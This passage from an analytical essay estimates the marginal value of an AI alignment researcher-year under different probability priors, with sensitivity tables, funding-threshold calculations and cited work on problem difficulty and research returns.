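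The deadline may be a tighter limit than money. By the post's estimate, NASA and Apollo used 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years between 1958 and 1972, an average of about 240,000 people at a time. A workforce of that size would take around four years to supply 1,000,000 researcher-years. So 1,000,000 is a generous ceiling if people need a solution within five years, and 3.5 million is a reasonable one if they have about as long as NASA and Apollo did.

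| Ceiling (researcher-years) | Share of the box beyond it, y = 10 million | Share of the box beyond it, y = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 3.5 million | 11% | 41% |
| 10 million | 0% | 33% |

With the ceiling at 1,000,000, raising the upper bound doubles the share of cases that no field could reach, from 25% to 50%. This is a big change for a government deciding whether to fund the largest possible programme.

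The cases beyond the ceiling have to leave the box when they become beyond-field weight. Suppose i is 20%, and the other 80% follows the running example's box. A quarter of that 80% lies above 1,000,000, so b is 20% and the middle weight m is 60%, spread between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The marginal chance is

0.60 / (10,000 × ln(1,000)) = 0.87 in 100,000

which is what the 20% impossible weight gave alone. If the analyst leaves the upper bound at 10 million after subtracting b, the hard cases count twice and the result is 0.65.

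### Where more effort can help

One researcher can treat very hard cases as impossible, but a large enough programme cannot. The table compares the stretched box with the original box plus a one-third weight on alignment being impossible. The two agree exactly until total effort passes 10 million.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success, y = 1 billion | Chance of success, y = 10 million and a third impossible |
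|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 67% | 67% |
| 100 million | 83% | 67% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 67% |

Suppose a government can already supply 1,000,000 researcher-years and is considering a programme a hundred times larger. The expansion adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success if the hard cases are merely hard, but only 17 if they are impossible. If a solution is worth $1 trillion, this changes the expansion's expected value by about $167 billion.

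The deadline would have to be much longer to have the same effect as a larger programme. If the field kept growing at 20% a year, total effort would take about 38 years to go from 10,000 to 10 million person-years, and the field would then employ around 1.8 million people. Only after that would it matter whether the remaining cases were very hard or impossible. A vast workforce of AI researchers could shorten the wait, but if the obstacle were the lack of a safe test, it would help only if it found one.

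In his 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa expected most solvable problems to have at least a 10% chance of being solved with 1,000 times the resources. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found the proof working with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independent programs had checked it.

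The proof supports Kwa's general view, since a problem he picked for its difficulty was solved within five years. It doesn't test the factor of 1,000, though, because the effort is hard to count. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays an account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The human time could be less than one researcher-year, but the total could be vast if Claude's work counts.

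The Riemann hypothesis also had two advantages that alignment lacks: mathematicians had stated it precisely, and software could check the proof before anybody understood it. A proposed solution to alignment might be just as long and obscure as that proof, and we would have no software like Lean to check whether it works.

In the running example, 1,000 times the work so far would bring total effort to 10 million researcher-years, the top of the box. Even with y at 1 billion, that much work would have a 60% chance of success after recognised failure. So anyone who thinks this chance is below 10% must assign more than 90% probability to alignment being impossible or needing more than 10 million researcher-years.

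Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible in theory, such as teleportation, and for those that nobody has a plan to attack. A commenter applied the second exception to alignment, noting that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of AI extinction risk, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If MIRI is right, much of the 10,000 researcher-years so far may have gone into work that could never have produced a solution. But the lack of a plan doesn't prove that none exists. Analysts who accept MIRI's view should lower their estimate of the marginal chance of success for researchers who follow existing approaches, but may still put a high value on someone with a new one.

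### What evidence of impossibility would be worth

Good evidence that alignment is impossible gives an individual researcher a reason to do something else, but it could be far more valuable to a government that can delay superintelligence.

Suppose the government must choose between two policies. It can fund a programme that brings total effort to 1,000,000 researcher-years and let developers build superintelligence at the deadline whether or not alignment has been solved, or it can block superintelligence permanently. Compared with building unaligned superintelligence, building it aligned is worth $1 trillion more and never building it is worth $400 billion more. With i at 20%, the programme has a 60% chance of success and an expected value of $600 billion before its costs, so it looks better than a permanent block.

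If the government could first find out for certain whether alignment was possible, it would switch to delay in the 20% of cases where it wasn't and gain $400 billion each time, so the information is worth $80 billion. Its value peaks at about $187 billion when i is 47%, where the two policies are equally good. Above that, the government would choose delay without the information, which then helps by revealing the cases where alignment is possible. When i is 60%, the information is worth $140 billion.

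Real evidence would be less reliable. An investigation might report "impossible" in 90% of impossible cases and 10% of solvable ones. Such a report would raise the weight on impossibility from 20% to 69%, enough to make delay the better choice. The investigation would be worth $44 billion. By contrast, Rice's theorem is true whether or not an aligned superintelligence can exist, so citing it should not change the decision.

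These amounts are large because the developers in the example build superintelligence even if the programme fails. If they would build it only after a recognised solution, they would delay anyway when the programme failed, and the evidence would save only research money. At Apollo's cost per person-year, the programme would cost about $60 billion, and learning beforehand whether it could succeed would save an average of $12 billion.

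MIRI wants that kind of rule. In a passage that Großmann quotes, it calls for an end to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This pause would give researchers time to solve alignment if it is only very hard, but governments would need to plan to keep the pause in place indefinitely if alignment is impossible. Großmann worries that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay other protections, such as preparing public institutions for AI-related harm. A government could pause AI development and work on these protections at the same time, but it would have more reason to pay for permanent protections if it thought the pause might be permanent.

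*How hard a problem is alignment* likewise treats clear evidence of impossibility as a decisive case for a pause, and clear evidence of Apollo-like difficulty as a case for much more funding. In the government's example, even inconclusive evidence would favour delay if it raised i above 47%. A convincing argument that people can't safely test any method for controlling a superintelligence might raise it that far, but another decade of slow progress probably wouldn't. At 20% growth, total effort would reach 62,000 researcher-years, and even if everyone knew that all of it had failed, an i of 20% would rise only to about 31%.

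## Replacing the flat prior with other shapes

The flat prior's sharp edges and level top were chosen because they make the arithmetic easy, but nobody believes that alignment could take 1,001 researcher-years and could not possibly take 999. Some results may therefore have little to do with anyone's actual beliefs. An analyst can find out which ones by redoing the calculation with a different curve that has the same middle and spread. A result that barely changes can be trusted whatever the exact shape, but if it changes a lot, the analyst has to decide which shape they believe.

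*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* gives some reason to expect a roughly flat prior. It considers a search through a branching tree of options, where returns are logarithmic if each extra step of depth adds the same gain. If every step offers ten options, searching four steps deep takes 10,000 tries and five steps takes 100,000. Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be at any depth therefore has a log-uniform prior over the number of tries needed. The essay gives less weight to a second argument, which starts from lines of inquiry whose promise varies over many orders of magnitude, because that starting point largely assumes the conclusion.

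### A smooth curve with the same spread

A log-normal prior is a bell curve over the logarithm of effort. The running example's box has its midpoint at 100,000 researcher-years, and its standard deviation on the natural-log scale is w/√12, or 2.66. A log-normal prior with the same midpoint and standard deviation (σ) gives

marginal chance = φ(u) / (zσ), where u = ln(z/100,000) / σ

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At z = 10,000, u is −0.87 and the marginal chance is 1.03 in 100,000, about 5% below the box's 1.09.

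| Total effort z | Chance of success, box | Chance of success, log-normal | Marginal chance per 100,000, box | Marginal chance per 100,000, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0.5% | 0 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 4% | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 19% | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.109 | 0.150 |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 81% | 0.0109 | 0.0103 |

At z = 1,000, the log-normal figure is less than a third of the flat prior's. Below z = 1,000, the flat prior gives no chance of success, while the log-normal gives a small one. Under the log-normal, doubling total effort from 100 to 200 adds half a percentage point to the chance of success, compared with 7.5 points for any doubling within the flat prior's range. The marginal chance per researcher-year at 100 still looks large because one year is 1% of the total.

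The close match at 10,000 is partly luck, because the two curves cross at about 11,800 and 849,000 researcher-years, and 10,000 is near the first crossing. But the closeness doesn't depend much on how the analyst matches the spreads. Treating 1,000 and 10,000,000 as the log-normal's 5th and 95th percentiles gives an estimate of 1.02, and so does treating them as its 1st and 99th. The matched log-normal narrowly fails the 30% test for ignorance, since it puts 33% of its probability in the factor-of-ten range around 100,000. Widening it until it passes lowers the estimate to 0.99.

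Two earlier results about the bounds hold up less well. Raising the upper bound from 10 million to 1 billion lowers the flat prior's estimate by a third. A log-normal matched to the wider flat prior gives 0.51, a fall of about half. That is still a small change for a hundredfold increase in the bound, so logarithmic returns do limit the effect of large errors in the upper bound, but less than the flat prior suggests.

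The second result, that two people can disagree about the field's chances and still put the same value on a researcher, depends on the flat prior. If research turns out to be five times less productive than an analyst assumed, both bounds of that prior rise fivefold, but the estimate stays at 1.09 because the prior is flat between them. The log-normal's median rises to 500,000, which puts 10,000 further down the slope of the curve and halves the estimate to 0.51. People with bell-shaped beliefs who disagree about difficulty will therefore usually disagree about a researcher's value too.

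### A prior with no upper edge

The Pareto prior drops the upper bound altogether. Suppose somebody knows only that z researcher-years have failed and has no idea of the scale of the problem. Let S(k) be their probability that alignment needs more than k times the effort already spent. If they later learn that ten times as much effort has also failed, and they still have no idea of the scale, their beliefs about the next multiple should look just as they did before. This requires S(jk) = S(j) × S(k) for any multiples j and k, and the smooth solutions are powers:

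S(k) = k^(−α)

The chance that the next researcher-year succeeds is then α/z. The flat prior gives the same formula with 1/ln(y/z) in place of α. A larger α means an easier problem.

Assuming ignorance determines the form of the curve but not the value of α. Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating α from a very broad class of already-solved problems, but thought most people would find it easier to choose a sensible width for a box. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project crosspost, a reader asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't really defending the choice and referred the reader to a paper that did.

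Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, applied the Pareto distribution to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most tasks people can. They forecast when researchers would have a clear path to AGI, a stage they compared to a plane taxiing to the runway. In one of their three justifications, they suppose that success arrives at a constant but unknown rate. If the rate is high, success comes early, so each failure shifts belief towards lower rates. Averaging over the rates that remain produces a Pareto tail.

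Laplace's rule of succession is a simple version of this. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each researcher-year counts as one attempt, the next one after 10,000 failures has a 10 in 100,000 chance, about seven times the box's estimate after recognised failure. Laplace's rule corresponds to an α of 1, which is optimistic for alignment because every doubling of effort would halve the remaining chance of failure.

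α must be 1/ln(1,000), or about 0.145, to match the box after 10,000 failed researcher-years. The next researcher-year is then worth the same under both priors, but the two priors give different longer-term forecasts. The table assumes that people know the first 10,000 researcher-years have failed.

| Total effort | Chance of success, box | Chance of success, log-normal | Chance of success, Pareto |
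|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 67% | 76% | 49% |
| 10 million | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| 10 billion | 100% | over 99.9% | 86% |

At 1,000 times the work so far, the flat prior implies certain success, while the Pareto prior leaves a 37% chance of failure. One researcher can ignore this difference, but a government planning a programme of 10 million researcher-years can't. It should be wary of a forecast that reaches 100% only because the flat prior needs an upper limit.

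The Pareto prior also has an infinite expected difficulty whenever α is 1 or less. With α at 0.145, the chance that the problem exceeds a given difficulty falls by only 28% each time that difficulty rises tenfold, so the average grows without limit. This doesn't affect the value of the next researcher-year, but it does mean that a funder should ask for the chance of success at a given budget instead of the average cost of a solution.

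MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice announcing Fallenstein and Mennen's work, quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median does. In the running example, α is 0.145 and there is an even chance that alignment needs no more than 1.2 million researcher-years in total. If we keep that median but assume that every further year has the same known chance of success, the next researcher-year has a 0.058 in 100,000 chance. This is 25 times lower than the Pareto figure, so a researcher's value can't be estimated well from median difficulty alone.

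### Constant log-odds

Some alignment researchers prefer to measure progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Suppose the field solves alignment if the quality of its research passes some unknown bar, and that quality is also uncertain, with a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one). If each piece of work shifts the whole distribution upwards by the same amount, each adds the same log-odds of success wherever the bar is.

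To compare this with the box, let each doubling of total effort add the same log-odds. The odds of success by z are then

(z / M)^k

where M is the median difficulty and k says how quickly effort improves the odds. With M at 100,000 and the same spread as the box, k is 2π/w, or 0.68, and each doubling multiplies the odds by 1.6. If p is the chance of success by z, the marginal chance is

k × p × (1 − p) / z

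In the running example, the chance of success, p, is 17%, and the next researcher-year raises it by 0.97 in 100,000, about 10% less than under the flat prior. As in Forethought's essay on flourishing, extra work matters most when the chance of success is 50%. The next table varies only p, keeping total effort at 10,000 and k at 0.68.

| Chance of success by z | Chance after doubling total effort | Marginal chance per 100,000 | Value of a researcher-year |
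|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.007 | $68,000 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.07 | $0.7 million |
| 17% | 25% | 0.97 | $9.7 million |
| 50% | 62% | 1.71 | $17.1 million |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.07 | $0.7 million |

Someone who gives the field a 1% chance of success values a researcher about a fourteenth as much as someone who gives it 17%, and a further tenfold drop in that chance cuts the value almost tenfold. With a flat prior of the same width, the value is still 1.09 in 100,000 even when the prior is placed so that total effort has covered only 1% of its range. Anyone who thinks success is very unlikely should therefore be suspicious of a flat prior that gives their work a high value.

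But the pessimist and the moderate can still agree about which projects are best. If one project adds twice the log-odds of another, it is worth about twice as much to both of them. Log-odds are therefore useful for choosing between alignment projects. To compare alignment with an unrelated career, however, the pessimist has to convert log-odds back into a probability, and most of the apparent value disappears.

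### Very easy or never

A prior could also have most of its probability at the two ends. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued for something like this in an online debate about whether slow AI progress would give people time to notice and fix alignment failures. He thought that people nearly always notice a problem within minutes or not at all, depending on whether they know the right question to ask. His example was a popular portable air conditioner that draws hot air into the rest of the house. A buyer who hasn't noticed this in six months is unlikely to notice it in the next 50 years.

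A critic replied that people can find a problem without understanding it. The Romans didn't know how malaria spreads, but they connected it with bad air. People can make that kind of connection in 50 years even if they can't in six months. The critic also pointed out that alignment researchers are nothing like typical air conditioner buyers.

The deeper disagreement was about priors. The critic preferred the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior for an unknown success rate, which favours very high and very low rates but still gives some probability to the rates in between. He said Wentworth needed a much more extreme version, with nearly all the probability at the two ends. Wentworth answered that he did put a lump of probability on a rate of exactly zero, because a coin that lands heads 50 times in a row more likely has two heads than a tiny chance of landing tails. The critic accepted the lump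 but said it showed only that some problems are never found, not that the others are found quickly. He wasn't persuaded by Wentworth's remaining argument, the one about knowing the right question.

In terms of researcher-years, the critic's prior leads to a Pareto tail with an α of 0.5, which gives the next researcher-year a 5 in 100,000 chance of success after 10,000 have failed. More extreme versions have a smaller α. The running example's α of 0.145 is already well towards Wentworth's end of the range, so someone who accepts the flat prior has already accepted a good part of his view.

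I think the critic has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Wentworth mainly defended the claim that some problems are never found, which is separate from the claim that few problems take a middling amount of time. One of his own illustrations even includes problems that take a middling amount of time. In it, people can find 80% of problems, half of them in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the next four, and so on. Apart from the 20% that nobody finds, this is close to a Pareto tail with an α of 1. His claim was also about noticing problems by trial and error. He thought more time would still help people build mathematical tools for looking inside AI systems, so his view doesn't imply that few problems in alignment research as a whole take a middling amount of time.

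If intermediate difficulties are unlikely, a researcher is worth far less. For example, someone might assign 10% probability to the running example's range and 45% each to "fewer than 1,000 researcher-years" and "never".

| Probability left in the box | Marginal chance per 100,000, prior | Marginal chance per 100,000, after recognised failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
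| 1% | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Failure helps a little by ruling out the easy cases, but most of the probability then moves to "never". With 10% of the probability in the box, the estimate after failure is a seventh of the original, and with 1% it is less than a sixtieth.

Evidence about the middle would have to come from problems that people or machines have attempted with very different amounts of effort. If the middle is thin, the share of problems solved should rise quickly and then stay level through several further doublings of effort. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the opposite for language models that make repeated attempts at maths problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially as attempts increase. But averaged over 128 problems, the shortfall from complete success shrinks only as a power of the number of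 attempts, because many problems have success rates close to zero without being hopeless. The Pareto prior comes from the same mixing of unknown rates. However, exam-style problems with known answers are poor evidence about how many research problems belong in the "never" group.

Open research problems are a better comparison. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt and a computer check of every solution. About 3% of attempts succeeded, or roughly $10,000 per solution. In additional runs, four of the solutions cost more than $300, and the systems solved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts. So failing once didn't mean a problem was out of reach, and more spending solved more problems. But the extra spending covered a far narrower range than the factors of ten in an alignment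 prior, and the study calls for systematic work on how solutions grow with budget.

For alignment itself, a team could plant hidden flaws in many AI models and give groups of auditors anywhere from a day to several years to find them. If having a thousand times longer helped auditors find hardly any more flaws, that would be good evidence of a thin middle in the distribution of difficulty, at least for finding flaws. The same result from a single group would be less convincing, because its members might all be using the same bad approach.

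*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models this ambiguity. In the model, a problem is either easy or hard, each approach either can work or can't, and the solver sees only whether they have succeeded. If the success rate on hard problems is zero, the two types are "easy" and "never". Suppose the two are equally likely at first, each approach to an easy problem has a 30% chance of being workable, and a thorough attempt with a workable approach succeeds 90% of the time. One failed approach then lowers the chance that the problem is easy from 50% to 42%, and five lower it to 17%. If most of the first 10,000 researcher-years went into variations on a few ideas, their failure is weak evidence that alignment belongs in the "never" group.

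Wu also finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Returning is worthwhile only if the solver doesn't know how hard the problem is. Failures with other approaches can then reveal that it is hard, which makes it more likely that an abandoned approach was sound and needed more time.

An analyst who can't decide between the box and the thin middle can put weight on both. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did something similar in a framework for forecasting AGI. It assigned weights to several probability distributions over the inputs AGI might need, such as researchers and computing power, then adjusted each weight according to how much probability the distribution had given to AGI not being built by the end of 2020. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to the full box and to the version with 10% in the box. After 10,000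 failed researcher-years, the weight on the thin version falls to 41%, because it gave a higher probability to an early solution. The combined marginal chance is 0.94 in 100,000. This is about two-thirds of the full box's figure, a much smaller reduction than if the analyst had been certain that the middle was thin.

### When early effort has rising returns

Under the box, each researcher-year is worth less than the one before. A known minimum task changes this. Suppose every solution includes 5,000 researcher-years of routine testing, and the unknown part of the work follows the running example's box. Nothing can succeed before 6,000 researcher-years. Above that, only the effort beyond the routine 5,000 counts towards the unknown part, and the marginal chance is

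1 / [(z − 5,000) × w]

At z = 10,000 this is 2.17 in 100,000, twice the original figure. If the routine part takes 9,000 researcher-years, the figure is ten times the original, because the field has just reached the region where success is possible. If it takes 9,500, the next researcher-year adds nothing. A fixed task can therefore raise or lower the estimate, and an analyst who knows about one should subtract the researcher-years it takes before applying the formula.

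A known slow method changes the prior at the other end. Nobody has such a method for alignment, but suppose people had a dependable way to solve it in 100,000 researcher-years, and the only question was whether they could find a quicker one. Half of the box's probability, covering all the cases that would have needed more than 100,000 researcher-years, then moves to exactly 100,000. At z = 10,000 the next researcher-year still has a 1.09 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, but the one that completes the slow method has a 50% chance.

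Smooth priors can have rising returns too, but only at the very start or when beliefs are fairly narrow. Under the matched log-normal, the marginal chance rises until about 85 researcher-years, which alignment passed long ago. With constant log-odds, it rises at first only if k is above 1, which requires a spread no wider than that of a box covering 2.7 factors of ten. Someone who can't estimate alignment's difficulty to within an order of magnitude needs a specific reason besides that uncertainty, such as a fixed task or a minimum size for a useful team, to expect rising returns at today's total.

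*Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) analyses how to budget for projects whose chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. Small investments achieve almost nothing, a middle range achieves a lot, and returns diminish after that. The paper cites data on 4,274 lines of business within firms, in which the chance of obtaining any patent followed an S-shape as research spending rose. This is only loose evidence about alignment, because routine patents are much easier to get than a single breakthrough.

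Their main result is that a small enough budget should all go to one project. In one of their examples, a project succeeds for certain with a budget of 1, and its chance of success with a budget of x is

x² / [x² + 2(1 − x)²]

With a total budget of 0.6, a project that gets everything has a 53% chance of success, while two such projects that split the money equally have only about an 8% chance each. Up to a total of 1, one project should get everything. Between 1 and about 1.2, both should get something, but unequal amounts. As the total rises through this range, the smaller budget grows from zero faster than the total does, so the larger budget shrinks from 1 to about 0.6. Above a total of about 1.2, the two projects should share the money equally.

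For alignment, this would favour funding one approach adequately over giving a dozen too little each. But Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that the funder knows each project's curve, which alignment funders don't. Wu's model shows why trying several approaches is valuable when nobody knows which ones can work.

Rising returns also mean that multiplying one researcher's value by the number of researchers undervalues a large programme. Adding n researcher-years to z raises the chance of success by n times the average marginal chance between z and z + n, which is higher than the marginal chance at z when returns are rising. Under the flat prior, the marginal chance falls as effort grows, so the multiplication overvalues the programme. Doubling effort from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, but multiplying the value of the first added researcher-year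 by 10,000 gives 10.9 points.

If others will supply 50,000 of the 100,000 researcher-years that the slow method needs, one more year adds 0.22 in 100,000 to the chance of success. Multiplying that by 50,000 gives about 11 percentage points, but a programme that supplies all 50,000 remaining years raises the chance from 42% to 100%, a gain of 58 points. If a solution is worth $1 trillion, the programme is worth about $575 billion, while its members' separate values add up to only $109 billion. Most of the difference depends on finishing, since a programme that stopped halfway would add only 4.4 points. A funder therefore has to be able to commit to the whole amount, and each recruit has to believe that the others will stay.

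Côté and Steuwer (2022) make a related criticism in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They argue that charity evaluation assumes benefits change continuously with a programme's scale, and that this is false in many cases. *Concave and convex altruism* likewise warns that simple rules about giving to the best marginal opportunity can fail for projects with increasing returns, but adds that uncertainty about such a project's cost can restore diminishing returns in expectation.

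Uncertainty about the requirement can remove a large programme's advantage per researcher-year. If alignment certainly needs 20,000 researcher-years and others will supply 10,000, one extra year achieves nothing, while 10,000 extra years guarantee success. If the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000, one extra year has a 5 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, and 10,000 extra years have a 50% chance, which is 10,000 times as much. A funder therefore needs to know roughly where the threshold is to claim a bonus for scale, and hardly anyone claims to know this for alignment.

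## Running and reporting a full sensitivity test

For adding one researcher to today's total, a bell-curve prior gives nearly the same answer as a flat one. An analyst can therefore run the whole seven-step test with the simple formula, m/(zw), and use other shapes only for questions about large programmes.

1. Fix total effort z. Choose a deadline, decide whose work counts, and add up all of that work until the deadline.
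2. Set the bounds x and y in the same unit as z, and write down a reason for each before calculating anything.
3. Assign the default weight a, the impossible weight i and the beyond-field weight b. The middle weight m is whatever remains. Record whether these are beliefs from before the work began or beliefs held today.
4. Compute m/(zw). If the weights date from before the work began, the deadline is today and nobody has recognised a solution, divide by 1 − rs, where r is the chance that people would recognise a solution and s is the chance that they already have one.
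5. Vary each input alone, over a range that somebody would defend.
6. Vary together the inputs that move together.
7. Find the point at which each input would change the decision.

An analyst who changes one weight has to change at least one other, because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose a is 30%, m is 50%, and i and b together are 20%, and the analyst raises a to 40%. If the extra 10 percentage points come from m, a researcher's value falls by a fifth. If they come from i, the value doesn't change. If they come from all the other weights in proportion to their size, the value falls by a seventh. All three are legitimate tests, but they represent different changes in belief, so the analyst has to say which one they ran.

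### Three profiles

Suppose three people agree that total effort is 10,000 researcher-years and that a solution is worth $1 trillion, but disagree about nearly everything else.

| | Optimist | Middle view | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weight a | 80% | 30% | 1% |
| Impossible and beyond-field weight, i + b | 2% | 20% | 69% |
| Middle weight m | 18% | 50% | 30% |
| Bounds of the box | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 to 10 million | 1,000 to 1 billion |
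| Chance of success by z | 89% | 42% | 6% |
| Marginal chance per 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Value of a researcher-year | $3.9 million | $5.4 million | $2.2 million |

The optimist gives the field about 15 times the pessimist's chance of success, yet the highest of the three values is only 2.5 times the lowest. The extra year can matter only if the difficulty is just above 10,000. The optimist expects the field to succeed without the year, the pessimist expects it to fail even with it, and the person in between gives that range the most probability.

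The optimist's weights and bounds also move the value in opposite directions. Starting from the middle view, cutting m to 18% lowers the marginal chance from 0.54 to 0.20 in 100,000. Lowering the upper bound to 100,000 then doubles it to 0.39, because the 18% is spread over half as many factors of ten. For the pessimist, both changes lower the value. The smaller m reduces it from 0.54 to 0.33, and the higher upper bound then reduces it to 0.22. Changing only the weights would underestimate the optimist's figure by half.

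An optimist's and a pessimist's inputs give the ends of the range for the chance of success, but not for a researcher's value. To find the ends for value, the analyst has to combine the inputs that raise it, then the inputs that lower it. With m at 90% and an upper bound of 100,000, a researcher-year is worth $19.5 million. With m at 1% and an upper bound of 1 billion, it is worth $72,000. Both profiles are extreme, and the high one fails Cotton-Barratt's 30% test for ignorance because it puts 45% of the probability in a single factor of ten.

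Most of the collapse in the low profile comes from m. With m at 1% and the running example's bounds, the marginal chance is 0.011 in 100,000 and a researcher-year is worth about $109,000, between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the figures in the table. Two people who disagree widely about alignment could both set m at 1%. One might put 95% on alignment being solved by default and 4% on it being out of reach, while the other puts 1% on default and 98% on out of reach. They would value a researcher identically, even though the first gives the field a 95% chance of success and the second gives it 1%.

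The profiles look different again if people would have recognised a solution had one been found. The next table gives the marginal chance per 100,000, treating the weights as beliefs held before the work began and setting the deadline at today.

| Chance of recognising a solution, r | Optimist | Middle view | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
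| 100% | 3.55 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

Failure barely affects the pessimist, who expected it. It surprises the optimist, who must give up the 80% probability on default and half of the box, and then puts most of the remaining probability between 10,000 and 100,000. With perfect recognition, the optimist values a researcher 15 times as highly as the pessimist does. Changing r can therefore reverse the order of the three views, so a published estimate that omits it is incomplete.

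### Which inputs matter most

A factor-of-two change in m or z affects the marginal chance much more than the same change in either bound. The marginal chance is proportional to m and, with the bounds fixed, to 1/z, so halving m or doubling z halves it. Doubling the upper bound from 10 million to 20 million lowers it by about 7%, and doubling the lower bound raises it by about 8%. The researcher's estimated value is also proportional to the worth of a solution, so a factor of two there matters as much as a factor of two in z.

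But people are not equally unsure about every input. Somebody who knows m to within a tenth but y only to within a factor of 10,000 should worry more about y. The next table therefore varies each input of the middle view over a range that has some support. The range for z runs from the lowest published count of past work to the total after ten more years of 20% growth.

| Input varied alone | Range | Marginal chance per 100,000 | Highest divided by lowest |
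|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort z | 3,600 to 62,000 | 1.51 to 0.09 | 17 |
| Default weight a, taken from m | 1% to 75% | 0.86 to 0.05 | 16 |
| i + b, taken from m | 0% to 60% | 0.76 to 0.11 | 7 |
| Upper bound y | 100,000 to 1 billion | 1.09 to 0.36 | 3 |
| Chance of recognising a solution, r | 0% to 100% | 0.54 to 0.94 | 1.7 |
| Lower bound x | 100 to 5,000 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 1.5 |

The order is fairly robust, though the numbers in the last column depend on the ranges. Varying the upper bound by a factor of 10,000 changes the result by a factor of three, while varying z by a factor of 17 changes it by a factor of 17. The rank of r depends on the profile. It has little effect on the result for the middle view, but it changes the optimist's result ninefold and would rank above i and b there.

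The procedure ends with a decision, because a ranking alone isn't enough to act on. Suppose a researcher costs $300,000 a year, and a funder will pay only if the expected value is higher. Starting from the middle view, the funder can calculate how far each input would have to change, on its own, before the hire stopped being worthwhile.

| Input | Middle view | Point at which the value falls to $300,000 |
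|---|---|---|
| Middle weight m | 50% | 2.8% |
| Total effort z | 10,000 | 181,000 |
| Worth of a solution | $1 trillion | $55 billion |
| Factors of ten spanned by the box | 4 | 72 |

Nobody will defend a box spanning 72 factors of ten, so this funder can stop arguing about the upper bound. Some people do put the middle weight below 2.8%, however, and total effort would reach 181,000 in about 16 years at 20% growth, or much sooner if work by AI systems counts. The funder should spend the remaining research time on the middle weight and total effort.

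### Averaging over several priors

Suppose an analyst can't choose between two upper bounds and considers the ranges 1,000 to 100,000 and 1,000 to 1 billion equally likely, with m at 100%. There are at least three ways to combine the two ranges, and they give different estimates.

| Method | Marginal chance per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Average the two upper bounds (about 500 million) | 0.76 |
| Average the two widths (four factors of ten) | 1.09 |
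| Average the two marginal chances | 1.45 |

Only the last is right. If there is a 50% chance that the narrow box is correct, the next researcher-year has a 50% chance of being worth 2.17 in 100,000 and a 50% chance of being worth 0.72 in 100,000, so averaging the densities gives 1.45 in 100,000. Using the average width happens to reproduce the running example exactly, but the result is a quarter too low because it spreads out the probability that the narrow box concentrates near z.

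The same care applies to z, which is also in the denominator. If total effort is equally likely to be 10,000 or 100,000, the average marginal chance is 0.60 in 100,000. Using the average effort of 55,000 instead gives 0.20 in 100,000, a threefold underestimate, because most of the value lies in the case where the field stays small. The marginal chance is proportional to the middle weight, m, so an analyst who is unsure only about m can use its average.

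If failure so far is evidence, the weights on the priors must change too. Open Philanthropy's AGI forecast does this by lowering the weight of priors that gave success by now a higher probability. In one example, two priors start with equal weight, one giving AGI a 1-in-100 chance in the first year of research and the other 1 in 1,000. After 64 years without AGI, their weights are 39% and 61%. The starting weights must not already account for the failure, or the update will count it twice.

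If the three alignment profiles start with equal weights and recognition is perfect, reweighting for 10,000 failed researcher-years leaves the optimist with 7% of the weight, the middle view with 35% and the pessimist with 58%. The combined marginal chance is then 0.71 in 100,000. Without the reweighting it would be 1.58 in 100,000, because the optimist's estimate of 3.55 would still have a third of the weight. Even at 7%, the optimist's view contributes about a third of the combined value, so a funder who dropped it as too unlikely would lose a large part of the estimate.

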